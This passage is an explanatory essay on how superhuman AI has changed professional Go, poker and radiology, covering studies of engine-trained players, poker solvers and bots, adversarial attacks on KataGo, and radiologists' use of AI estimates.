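*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) has the longest record, covering 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. For each move, the researchers used KataGo to simulate 10,000 continuations and estimate the player's chance of winning. They rated a decision higher the closer this chance came to the chance after the AI's own choice.

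They measured novelty by checking up to 60 moves of each game for the first move with no precedent in the records. A game whose first new move came at move 9 scored higher than one whose first new move came at move 15.

Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reports that decision quality stayed roughly level for 66 years and began to climb after 2016–17. Novelty rose sharply at the same time, with most new moves now coming by move 35. Before AlphaGo, new moves contributed less to decision quality on average than familiar ones, but afterwards they contributed more. Shin's team found that memorising engine sequences couldn't fully explain the better decisions and probably didn't explain the novelty.

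KataGo is the same kind of program that professionals study, so their scores under this method would rise even if they had learned only to agree with engines, which matters only if it helps them win games against people.

Choi and colleagues have evidence on that. They used Leela Zero to analyse 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019, concentrating on the first 30 moves of each game, 15 by each player. If *h*ₙ is a player's chance of winning after their *n*th move, in percent, and *a*ₙ is the chance after the engine's preferred move, the quality of the player's opening is

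*Q* = (1/15) × Σ (*h*ₙ − *a*ₙ), summed over *n* = 1 to 15

A player who always chose the engine's move would score zero. Before Leela's 2017 update, the average move scored −2.47, meaning it lowered the player's chance of winning by about two and a half percentage points. The average loss then fell by 0.756 points, or 30.5%. Players made a third fewer serious errors (moves that cut the chance of winning by at least ten points), and the worst mistake in a typical game shrank by 22%.

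Players under 27, whom Choi's team expected to use engines more, improved more than older players. Their win rate against them rose from 53.1% in 2015–16 to 58.5% in 2017–19. Some of that rise would have happened anyway as the older players aged, and the gain was 2.4 percentage points in a model that adjusts for other differences. Even this smaller gain suggests that the moves engines rate highly win games between people.

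Choi's team had no group of professionals without access to engines, and no data on how much each player used them. But there is good circumstantial evidence that engines caused the improvement. Players chose the engine's top move more often, the improvement was smaller in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was lower, and the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a much weaker program, had no visible effect. Gaessler and Piezunka found that chess players gained from machines only while the machines were stronger than they were. Go engines were stronger than all the professionals, and professionals at every level improved.

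### Has the gap between players narrowed?

The improvement was largest in the opening. Choi's team found that younger players' extra gain averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180, which implies roughly 0.02 points per move after move 30. Players are least able to calculate what follows in the opening, and the same positions recur there, so an answer learned at home is most likely to be useful.

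Weaker professionals gained slightly more than strong ones. The bottom fifth improved by up to 49.3% and the top tenth by up to 44.8%.

Lee Sedol believes the opposite has happened. In a July 2026 lecture reported in 서울신문's *'알파고 대국' 10주년 맞은 이세돌 "상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해"* (2026), he said AI had widened the gap in ability because the top players make better use of it. *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026) reports that he said in September that understanding about three of every ten moves an AI suggests is enough to make someone a top player. He compared the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo, the South Korean world number one, to the difference between heaven and earth.

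Lee's comparison with Shin is weak evidence, since Lee retired in 2019 and is now in his forties. His broader claim may still be right. Choi's data stop in 2019 and mostly concern the opening, where a weaker player can catch up by memorising. Once everyone has done that, the advantage goes to players who understand why the engine's moves work and can apply the ideas in unfamiliar positions. The gap between stronger and weaker players could therefore have narrowed in the first 30 moves and widened in the rest of the game. Comparing the spread of professional ratings in 2019 and 2026 would be a better test than personal impressions.

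### Training to match the engine

Professionals now train by reproducing the engine's moves as closely as they can, according to AI Productivity's *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves*. Most have memorised the same recommended openings, so the personal opening styles of earlier champions have largely disappeared. Lee says players used to spend the day before a match resting or looking through old games, but now practise against AI until just before they play.

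Engines have also displaced a social part of the job. After a game, players used to replay it together and argue about where the turning point was. Shin Jin-seo has said this became almost meaningless once an engine could show how much each move hurt a player's position. He also says AI training has helped his game without limit.

*The dual edges of AI: Advancing knowledge while reducing diversity* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer run of games, from 2003 to 2021, and supports the complaint about sameness. Diversity can fall while novelty rises, because a game counts as novel if it departs early from everything in the archive. Hundreds of professionals can depart from a century of tradition by borrowing the same few patterns and still reach full-board positions that nobody has recorded.

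Players have to think for themselves once they leave the memorised moves, and much of the contest has moved to the middle game. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measure how interconnected middle-game positions have become. They treat each group of stones and each disputed area as a point in a network. To find the links, they use KataGo to predict who will own each part of the board, add stones at random, and record which predictions change together. They give more weight to links between neighbours, between groups close to capture, and around large disputed areas.

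Their measure of tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths. If two groups share a link of strength *w*, the tension is *w*. Ten such pairs in separate parts of the board also give *w*, because players can settle each fight on its own. Four groups that are all linked to one another with strength *w* give 3*w*, because a move that affects one affects the rest.

Tension in professional games was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007. It then rose, peaked in 2016–19 and settled above its old level, though slightly below Leela Zero's in the middle game. Professionals now leave more of the board unresolved for longer. They haven't simply copied where engines put their stones, since habits such as the distance between successive moves don't explain the rise.

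But the trend began in 2008, so AlphaGo can't have started it. Cerioli and colleagues note that early versions of Crazy Stone appeared around then. But professionals seem to have had little reason to imitate a program they could easily beat, and even the 2015 version didn't improve their moves. More likely, professionals' style was already changing and strong engines sped up the change.

In games that remain balanced, players' error rate still climbs steadily through the late middle game, while engines' error rate seems to stay low. As in chess, the human mistakes that decide the result come in the part of the game that players can't prepare for.

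Engines may have opened the profession to people outside the best study groups. Players once had to discuss a loss with strong colleagues to understand it, which put women at a disadvantage in a field run mostly by and for men. Now anyone with a good computer can get better analysis than those groups could offer. In 2022 South Korea's Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament (Griffin, 2026, *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*). She was already the world's top female player, so one final doesn't prove that engines made the difference. A steady rise in the number of women reaching the late rounds would be stronger evidence.

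### Whether Go is still an art

Lee retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, telling the Yonhap news agency that he couldn't become the best when an AI was unbeatable. In 2026 he told Michelle Kim of MIT Technology Review that he had learned Go as an art, but "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art" (quoted in the forum thread *Article*, towforce 2026). China's Ke Jie, a former world number one, has complained that watching the same openings repeatedly has made professional Go less enjoyable.

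In *8 years later* (Lee, 2024), Lee wrote that Go is so complex that AlphaGo had to be creative as well as good at calculation. It bothers him that people reproduce its ideas without having any of their own. By September 2026 he was more hopeful about this. He said that after years of study, professionals understood the engines well enough that they had started playing a distinctly human Go again, building on AI's patterns.

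Both views are plausible because taste used to serve two purposes in Go. It helped players find good moves when nobody could calculate the answer, and it expressed what sort of game they wanted to play. Engines are now much better than players at finding good moves, but they often rate several moves about equally. A professional can then choose the one that leads to the kind of fight they enjoy, or the one this opponent will find hardest to answer. How much art remains in the game depends on how many players use that freedom, and prize money gives them a reason to put winning first.

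### Two stones against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He started each game with a handicap of two black stones already on the board (정, 2026, *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간*). A maths textbook publisher and the Korea Economic Daily organised the match.

Shin resigned the first game on 17 July after 245 moves, as 이 (2026) reports in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*. He won the second with a strategy he had spent more than a month preparing. On 21 July he won the third by 11.5 points, according to 권 (2026) in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다*.

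The usual compensation for moving second gives a rough idea of what two stones are worth. In an even game, White receives about 7 points because Black is half a move ahead on average, so a whole move is worth about 14. Two black stones with White to play put Black a move and a half ahead, or about 21 points. If White received only the half point that prevents ties, as is common in handicap games, KataGo won back around 9 points in the third game and still lost.

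Shin won with a very large head start, though the headline on that third-game report describes him as surpassing AI. Choi and colleagues write that top professionals have no chance on even terms. The result suggests that two stones are roughly enough to make the games competitive for the world's best human player, given a month to prepare. Three games are too few to measure the gap more precisely, since a player who won only 40% of such games would still win at least two out of three about 35% of the time.

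Ten years after AlphaGo, sponsors still thought it worthwhile to pay for a match whose even version would have been pointless.

### Who pays for professional Go

In 연 (2026), *"나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다"...이세돌 교수*, Lee calls himself someone who lost his job to AI. He has made a five-part television series, *Unemployed Lee Se-dol*, in which he tries washing skyscraper windows and delivering yogurt drinks. Since retiring, he has also lectured at universities and designed board games (Lee Yoon-seo, 2026, *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo*). But no tournament replaced him with AlphaGo. He retired because being the best human no longer meant enough to him, and younger professionals went on competing for the prizes.

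Those prizes can be large. Shin, ranked first in the world, earned $920,754 in 2020, while Japan's lower-ranked Iyama Yuta earned $1,179,456. Japan's Kisei tournament, sponsored by the Yomiuri Shimbun newspaper, pays its winner about $413,000. China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each hold more than ten major tournaments a year, sponsored by large companies. A professional's income therefore depends heavily on which sponsors' events they can enter, as well as on how well they play.

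Two champions' winnings are little guide to the fortunes of the other 1,200 or so professionals in Choi's data, whose average ranking was about 280th. Many professionals also teach, and the signs for teaching in South Korea are less encouraging. Myongji University stopped admitting students to its Go studies department, the world's first, in 2025, after citing financial difficulties and a decline in the number of players. It did so even though a 2018 law commits the government to promoting the game.

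Engines don't explain all of this. South Korea has one of the world's lowest birth rates, and its young people have plenty of other games to play. Chess also has strong engines, yet it boomed in the same years.

### A flaw that people can exploit

KataGo also had a weakness that an amateur could use to beat it without a handicap. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use the copy's network to predict its replies. It started against weaker versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. It eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

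Ordinary amateurs can beat the adversary, but it beats KataGo by steering the game towards a position where KataGo's stones form a ring around a small enemy group. The adversary's stones then close in around the ring from outside. A person can see the danger by counting the empty points the ring has left. KataGo keeps rating the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and then loses all of it at once.

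A program found this shape, but researchers did much of the work. They suspected that an engine could beat every professional and still be fragile, and they designed training to test this. Their first adversary won through a technicality in the scoring rules, by getting KataGo to pass too early. They blocked that trick and trained again, which led to the ring. They then worked out what the winning games had in common.

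One of them, the strong amateur Kellin Pelrine, learned the method from the adversary's games. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that he had won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based opponent without a computer's help. By then, professionals had studied with these engines for about six years without making the weakness widely known. They had been trying to learn from the engines' good moves, so they had little reason to steer them into strange positions.

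KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two stronger ones by training a new adversary against each. The adversaries won 91% of games against the KataGo version trained on ring positions, 81% against a version that had gone through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and 78% against an engine with a different type of neural network.

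Most of the successful new attacks were still variations on the ring. This makes Go an unusual case for the override condition. Someone who overruled KataGo whenever they disagreed with it would make its play much worse, but they could save games the engine would otherwise lose by stepping in only when a ring was forming. They would need to know about the flaw, but they wouldn't need to be a professional. People discovered the flaw by building a program to look for it.

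## Poker: playing against people after solvers

Poker professionals win their money from the people they play against. Sponsors fund many of the prizes in professional Go, but players fund the prizes at the World Series of Poker Main Event, the best-known poker tournament. Each entry in 2026 cost $10,000, and the totals in PokerNews' *WSOP Main Event Payouts Announced* (2026) imply that $9,300 of it went into the prize pool. The players as a group therefore lost 7% of their entry fees, and professionals can make a living this way only if other players keep losing money.

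In Texas hold'em, the most popular version of poker, each player receives two private cards and can combine them with up to five shared cards that the dealer turns face up. Players bet in four rounds as the shared cards appear. A player wins the pot (the money bet so far) by having the best hand at the end, or by betting until everyone else folds (gives up the hand). A bluff is a bet made with bad cards in the hope that everyone else folds.

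Because opponents can't see a player's cards, the right bet with one hand depends on what the player would do with other hands. If a player bet big only with excellent cards, opponents would soon start folding to those bets. Tuomas Sandholm, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Communications of the ACM that bluffing is "a mathematical phenomenon" rather than a psychological one, and that it emerges from poker algorithms without anyone programming it in.

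### Libratus and Pluribus

In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Sandholm and his student Noam Brown, played four professionals who specialised in two-player no-limit hold'em, where a player can bet everything at any time. The match lasted 20 days and 120,000 hands. Brown and Sandholm (2017) report that Libratus beat each of the four and won overall by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes. Strong professionals usually win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026).

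Each night of the match, Libratus also calculated better replies to the bet sizes the professionals had used most, so by probing for weaknesses they helped it fix them. Brown later recalled in an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that people hadn't believed anyone could beat top players by such a margin.

Most poker involves more than two players, which makes it harder to analyse than the two-player game. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm tested a second program, Pluribus, at six-player tables against people who had each won more than $1 million at poker. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* reports two experiments. In the first, five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13, played 10,000 hands against one copy of Pluribus, which won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands (standard error 2.5). In the second, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies and lost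 an average of 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands (standard error 1.5).

This evidence is weaker than the Libratus result. The 95% confidence interval for the first experiment runs from about zero to 10, and Ferguson's loss could easily have been bad luck. Still, Pluribus came out ahead in both experiments, which is unlikely to have happened by chance.

Paterson and Sanders (2025), in *Playing the Player*, a white paper about their own poker bot, object that Pluribus lost chips in the first experiment and won only after a statistical adjustment for luck. But Provost and colleagues point out that the adjustment is provably unbiased and cuts the standard deviation to about a third. The standard error of the unadjusted result would then be about 7.5. A program that was truly winning 4.8 would still show a loss over 10,000 hands about a quarter of the time, so the raw loss is very weak evidence against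 Pluribus.

Their complaint about Libratus is stronger: the four professionals could not lose their own money. They shared $200,000, with $20,000 guaranteed to each and the rest depending on their results, so a player who had fallen behind might have gambled to catch up. But this seems unlikely to explain the whole margin over 120,000 hands (Paterson and Sanders mistakenly give the length as 10,000).

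### What a solver computes

A solver is a program that computes a near-unbeatable strategy for a given poker situation. The user enters the shared cards, the pot size, the money each player has left, the hands each might hold and the bet sizes to consider.

Most solvers and poker programs have used a version of counterfactual regret minimisation. Two simulated players start by acting at random. After each hand, the program calculates how much more or less a player would have earned with each alternative action, and adds the difference to a running total for that action. It then chooses actions with higher totals more often. Over many repetitions, the average strategy in a two-player game approaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. A player who follows such a strategy, and takes each position equally often, can't lose on average, whatever the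 opponent does. That guarantee doesn't hold with three or more players, so the evidence that Pluribus plays well comes from its results.

Professionals study by comparing their choices with the solver's. Slashdot's *How AI Conquered Poker* quotes a New York Times Magazine article in which the professional Jason Koon looks up an ace and a queen of different suits. In that position the solver recommends checking (not betting) 39% of the time, betting 30% of the pot 51% of the time, and betting 70% of the pot the rest of the time. Koon also learned to make bets that professionals once thought odd, from a tenth of the pot to three times its size.

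Pluribus confirmed some conventional wisdom and contradicted some. It gave up "limping" (matching the big blind instead of raising) in nearly every position. But many professionals considered it a mistake to open a betting round after calling in the previous one, and Pluribus did this far more often than professionals did.

### A bluff that earns nothing

Long before solvers, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out the basic logic of bluffing using a simplified version of poker. According to an account quoted in *It seems that AI has solved poker* (2022), he found that players should bet big with their best hands and with a fixed proportion of their worst, set by the size of the bet relative to the pot.

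Suppose there is 100 in the pot and one round of betting left. Ann has either a hand that is certain to win or one that is certain to lose, and Bob has something in between. Ann can bet 100. If Bob calls (matches the bet), he risks 100 to win 200, so he breaks even when one in three of Ann's bets is a bluff:

(1/3) × 200 − (2/3) × 100 = 0

If she bluffs less than that, he should always fold, and if she bluffs more, he should always call. Now let *F* be the share of the time that Bob folds. Ann's bluff wins the 100 in the pot when he folds and loses her 100 bet when he calls, so on average it earns

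100 × *F* − 100 × (1 − *F*) = 200 × *F* − 100

Ann's average profit from a bluff is zero when Bob folds half the time. If he folds 70% of the time, each bluff earns 40 on average, and Ann should bluff with every bad hand.

Say she has a good hand half the time. To keep bluffs at a third of her bets, she bets all her good hands and half her bad ones. Her average winnings per hand, counting the 100 already in the pot, are as follows:

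| Ann's strategy | Bob calls 50% | Bob calls 30% | Bob always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff with half of her bad hands | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Bluff with all of her bad hands | 75 | 85 | 50 |

The unbeatable strategy earns Ann 75 per hand whatever Bob does, so it makes nothing extra from his habit of folding too much. Bluffing every time earns her 10 more per hand against that habit, but costs her 25 per hand if he catches on and calls every bet.

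Provost and colleagues call Bob's error a frequency mistake, because folding and calling are both reasonable here and he is wrong only in how often he does each. A value mistake is a choice that is itself wrong, such as folding a hand that was certain to win. Unbeatable play profits from value mistakes automatically, and professionals make enough of them that Libratus could win heavily while making essentially no attempt to exploit its opponents.

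### Can programs exploit a particular person?

Winning the most from a weak player requires noticing what that player does wrong. Pluribus played a fixed strategy, and Brown and Sandholm wrote in 2019 that existing methods of exploiting opponents needed too many hands to compete with people, except in small games. GTO Wizard, the company behind the benchmark, sells poker training built on its own AI, which it describes as superhuman, but Provost and colleagues at the company write that the AI doesn't currently adjust to specific opponents.

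Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a program to exploit an opponent's weaknesses using the record of earlier hands against that opponent. In Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game, it won about 1 big blind per hand from weak opponents, compared with about 0.5 for a similar program trained only against versions of itself. But the opponents were scripts with fixed flaws, whereas a person who keeps losing to the same trick may change how they play.

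Paterson and Sanders tested their bot, Patrick, against people for real money. In early 2023 it played 64,267 hands at one of the lowest stakes online, where the big blind is two cents. It won 13.8 big blinds per 100 hands before the site's fee (the rake) and 3.0 after it, or roughly $39 in two months. The average opponent lost 13.0 big blinds per 100 hands.

Paterson and Sanders estimate their margin of error at about 2 big blinds per 100 hands, which looks optimistic. Online no-limit games typically have a standard deviation of around 90 big blinds per 100 hands, which would make the standard error about 3.5. Patrick almost certainly beat its opponents before fees, but its profit after fees could have been luck. The trial doesn't show how much a good professional, or a program playing an unbeatable strategy, would have won at the same tables.

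Programs can certainly make money from weak players, but none of these studies compares how well programs and good professionals adapt to an individual opponent, so which does it better is still an open question. The people most likely to have the data run bots for profit and have no reason to publish it.

General-purpose AI models were well behind the specialised programs when Provost and colleagues tested them in early 2026. The best, GPT-5.3, lost to GTO Wizard's AI by 16 big blinds per 100 hands and misread the suits of its own cards about 2% of the time. GPT-4 had lost by 136, so the gap has been closing fast.

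### Live tables and online tables

Poker tournaments still draw large fields now that solvers exist. Sofen's *WSOP Main Event Registration Closes; How Big Did it Get?* (2026) reports that the Main Event usually drew 6,500 to 8,000 entries between 2006 and 2022. It reached a record 10,112 in 2024, seven years after Libratus. Entries then fell to 9,735 in 2025 and 9,208 in 2026, when the prize pool was $85.6 million. Richer players also have their own events, such as a tournament at the same series with a $100,000 buy-in, which drew 115 entries and had a prize pool of $11 million, according to PokerNews' *Prize Pool Confirmed* (2026).

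Part of the growth may be due to inflation rather than poker's appeal, since the Main Event has cost $10,000 since the 1970s and is now much cheaper in real terms. Entries also measure how many people want to play, not how many can make a living at it. In 2026, 1,382 places paid, so about 85% of entries lost the full $10,000.

Online poker players can't see whether their opponents are people or bots. Bloomberg's *The Geniuses Who Invented the World's Best Poker Bots* (2024) traces some of the strongest bots to a group of Russian students. Their operation grew into something like a corporation and sold franchises, according to Card Player's *New Report Details Major Siberian Poker Bot Operation*. The danger to professionals is indirect, because it comes from hobbyists leaving the game. In Newser's *Bots Threaten the Future of Online Poker* (2024), the Bloomberg reporter Kit Chellel warns that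 hobbyists are tired of losing to bots and are leaving, and that the game's economy would collapse without their money. His account includes no figures for how many have left, so it doesn't show how far online poker has shrunk.

A person can also cheat by consulting a solver during play, which the industry calls real-time assistance. In 2025 the poker site GGPoker, working with GTO Wizard, closed 31 accounts for breaking its fair-play rules. According to *Fedor Holz Says WSOP Bans Are Coming for Online Poker Cheaters*, Holz, the site's integrity ambassador, said such cheats would also be barred from the World Series of Poker, which GGPoker bought in 2024. GTO Wizard's role is a little awkward because it sells the kind of knowledge the cheats used during play.

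GGPoker has since gone much further, banning all third-party software after it emerged in September 2026 that attackers had used compromised third-party software to see players' screens, including their private cards. About 30 high-stakes players are known targets, according to Sofen (2026), in *Third-Party Software Company Impacted By Online Poker Cyber Attack Issues Statement*. The attack was ordinary hacking and needed no poker AI. PokerNews' *Online Poker Players on GGPoker Can No Longer Use a HUD* (2026) reports the ban and says automated warnings are due from 1 December. The site now also blocks screenshots and looks for anomalies in play, according to Mitchell (2026), in *GGPoker Bans HUDs, Adds Security Measures for Players*.

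The ban covers heads-up displays, or HUDs, which show statistics on each opponent during play. A HUD could show Ann that Bob folds 70% of the time. Without one, she has to notice his habit herself, so the ban makes an old human skill more valuable again.

Casinos can watch their players, but they face allegations of cheating too. In August 2026 the Hollywood Park card room in Los Angeles banned all electronic devices from its tables, much as chess organisers do. Sofen (2026) reports in *Are Phone Bans the Answer to Major Poker Cheating Allegations?* that the ban came after a caller to a poker channel alleged that players at the card room were cheating in teams. The caller also described a suspected scheme in Las Vegas in which a camera hidden in a hat read the cards as the dealer dealt them.

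### Who still has a place in the game

Live professionals have kept their role and still play in large tournament fields. Online professionals at low and middle stakes seem to have come under the most pressure, because bots are easiest to run where nobody looks closely at individual accounts. Nobody has published a count of either group, so these conclusions are based on incentives and reporting.

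Choosing the right game is still valuable, and solvers don't show which one to join. Patrick paid 10.8 big blinds per 100 hands in fees, so a player who won 5 per 100 from the same opponents before fees would have lost 5.8 after them. Moving to a table with weaker players or lower fees can be worth more than months of study with a solver.

Backers, who pay a player's entry fees or losses in return for a share of the winnings, also still have a role. With the standard deviation used above, a professional whose true win rate is 5 big blinds per 100 hands has about a 29% chance of being behind after 10,000 hands. Playing that many hands takes more than 300 hours at a live table, where players see perhaps 30 hands an hour. The Russian students who later built bots began by backing their friends, according to Longreads' *The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker* (2024).

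Coaches' position is harder to judge. A solver gives frequencies without reasons, and most people need help turning "bet 51% of the time" into something they can remember at the table. But training platforms also sell explanations and drills, as they do in chess, and there don't seem to be public figures on what coaches earn.

Policing poker has become a job for people who know the game well. John Andress, a former professional, is now head of game integrity at the company AceGuardian, according to PokerNews' *The Fight Against Poker Cheaters*. Some of the work in jobs like his exists because machines can help players cheat, as is also true for the analysts who investigate cheating in chess.

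### Composure with money at stake

Players call it "tilt" when frustration, tiredness or a run of losses makes them lose control of their decisions. If everyone can study the same solver, the remaining edge plausibly belongs to whoever stays calm with a lot of money at stake.

Some research supports this. *Sleep or Play Online Poker?* describes how players on tilt become more aggressive, take more risks and find it hard to stop. Experienced players more often use remedies such as leaving the table to cool down, but *Playing for keeps or just playing with emotion?* reports mixed evidence on whether experience reduces tilt. Much of this research is about gambling problems. *Tilt in Online Poker*, for example, treats tilt as a possible route to lasting addiction. This research doesn't establish how many mistakes high-stakes professionals make, or whether they make more when the stakes go up.

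The Libratus match is evidence that composure is not the main difference between people and programs. The professionals had none of their own money at risk and still lost by about three times what a strong professional usually wins. Calm players would have lost too. A bot never loses its composure, so staying calm gives a person no advantage over it. Composure earns money only against people who lack it, at tables that keep bots out.

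Researchers could test how much it is worth by taking the same players' hands at several stakes and using a solver to estimate how much each decision cost, much as Choi's team did for Go openings. This is harder in poker because players rarely show the cards they fold, and because a single hand can't reveal that a player makes a certain play too often or too rarely. Online sites have complete records, including private cards, so a site such as GGPoker could run the study.

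## Radiology: whether a doctor improves on the machine's reading

Radiology is a good place to test whether people keep a role because their skill still improves the result. Organisers can ban engines from a chess tournament because spectators come to watch people, but a hospital has no such reason to exclude a program that reads scans well, since patients mostly want the right diagnosis.

### How accurate the machines are

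AI does best on narrow questions, such as whether a mammogram (a breast X-ray) shows cancer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compares Google's mammography system with doctors on 115,973 past exams from Britain's National Health Service. The system caught 54.1% of cancers, against 43.7% for the first doctor to read each exam. Both figures are low partly because they count cancers that appeared during 39 months of follow-up. The system correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer, slightly fewer than the doctors' 95.2%. Some of its advantage in catching cancers may therefore have come from flagging exams as suspicious more readily, which a doctor could also do.

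Radiologists have outperformed the software in other tests. In an earlier study of German mammograms, which AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes, a different program caught 84.6% of cancers and cleared 91.3% of healthy women, while the average radiologist caught 87.2% and cleared 93.4%.

Accuracy can also drop when a program moves to new hospitals. These programs score each exam, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an exam counts as suspicious. If new equipment or a different mix of patients pushes the scores up, the same threshold flags more healthy women. When the researchers ran Google's system on 9,266 live cases at 12 British sites, without letting it affect care, the scores had shifted enough to require new thresholds.

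General-purpose models, which can answer questions about any image, were further behind in 2025. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) compared the leading ones with human experts and classified the models' errors in visual reasoning. The experts did much better. Those models are now more than a year old, so the result is a poor guide to current ones.

### What happened when radiologists saw the AI's answer

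In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested whether a doctor and an AI read scans better together. They recruited 227 professional radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford.

Every radiologist read X-rays under four conditions: with no other information, with an AI's estimates, with the patient's history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results), and with both the estimates and the history. For each possible abnormality, they moved a slider to give its probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

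The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and looked at 50 examples of its output.

Most of the radiologists saw each patient once. But 33 at a Vietnamese hospital group read X-rays of the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. Another 35 read X-rays of 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. In these two groups, the researchers could see how a doctor's opinion of the same X-ray changed.

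Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. "Accuracy" here means agreement with that average. The specialists had seen the patients' histories but the AI hadn't, which made the standard harder for it to meet.

The main results concern two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities in and around the heart. The researchers scored each reader by the chance that the reader gives a random patient with the condition a higher probability of having it than a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect reading scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. (Autor's figure of nearly two-thirds comes from an earlier version of the analysis.) The best possible combination of a radiologist's estimate with the AI's would have scored 0.88, so the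 radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's lacked.

Seeing the AI's estimates made the radiologists no more accurate on average. The AI influenced them, since the gap between their estimates and its own shrank by 18.3%, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the patient's history, however, reduced their average error by 4.0%.

In the experiment, radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Some summaries say that AI made radiologists less accurate, but this was true only when the AI was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) had already written in the abstract of the paper's first version that AI predictions did not uniformly improve diagnoses.

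### Why the doctors weighed it badly

Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how a doctor combines two pieces of evidence. Let *O* be the odds of disease that the doctor would give without the AI. Let *A* be how many times likelier the AI's estimate is for a patient with the disease than for one without it. The doctor's new odds are then

log(new odds) = *b* × log(*A*) + *d* × log(*O*)

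A perfect reasoner would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and would count in *A* only what the AI adds to what they already know. The radiologists' behaviour fitted a *b* of 0.26 and a *d* of 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own, which the researchers call automation neglect. This would do no harm by itself, because a doctor who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth.

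The harm came from the radiologists' second mistake, which was to treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence even though they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a doctor who sees a faint shadow puts the probability at 40%. The AI's estimate is 30%, three times the usual rate, so by itself it looks like further evidence of disease, with an *A* of about 3.9. Using the estimated weights, the doctor raises the probability to about 50%. But the AI's estimate probably already reflects the same shadow and treats it as weaker evidence of disease than the doctor did, so the doctor should probably have lowered the probability.

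The radiologists' estimates followed this pattern. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their own estimates on average, whereas perfect reasoning would have lowered them. According to the model, this second mistake leads the doctor to adjust the estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on AI advice, also found that people give such advice too little weight. More experienced or more accurate radiologists did not reliably gain more from the AI, but *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) found that those with a realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

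Practice might help too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced a program that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the program, or they may equally have slipped into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Agreement rates can't distinguish the two, and patients' death rate, which did not change, is too crude a measure to do so.

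### Giving each case to one reader

If doctors use the AI's answer badly, a hospital could decide case by case whether the doctor or the AI should read the image. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best way to do this for cloudy areas in the lungs. For each level of the AI's estimate, they compared the AI alone, the doctor alone and the doctor with the AI, counting the doctor's time as a $10 cost.

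Whether a doctor should take part depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. If that cost is under $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it is very large, doctors should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's estimate. The AI should still decide the cases where it is confident, because it outperforms even doctors who have seen its estimate in those cases.

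Two of the researchers later tested this kind of sorting on members of the public in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). Participants judged whether statements were true, with estimates from an AI. If an AI's confidence is accurate, following it when it is 95% sure gives the right answer 95% of the time. People who saw such confident estimates were right less often, so the best policy was to automate those cases and give people the rest. Showing people the AI's estimates on the remaining cases made no detectable difference.

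This time, people erred because they put too much weight on their own judgment, though they gave the AI's estimates about the right weight. If some radiologists do the same, training doctors to trust AI more might not fix the problem.

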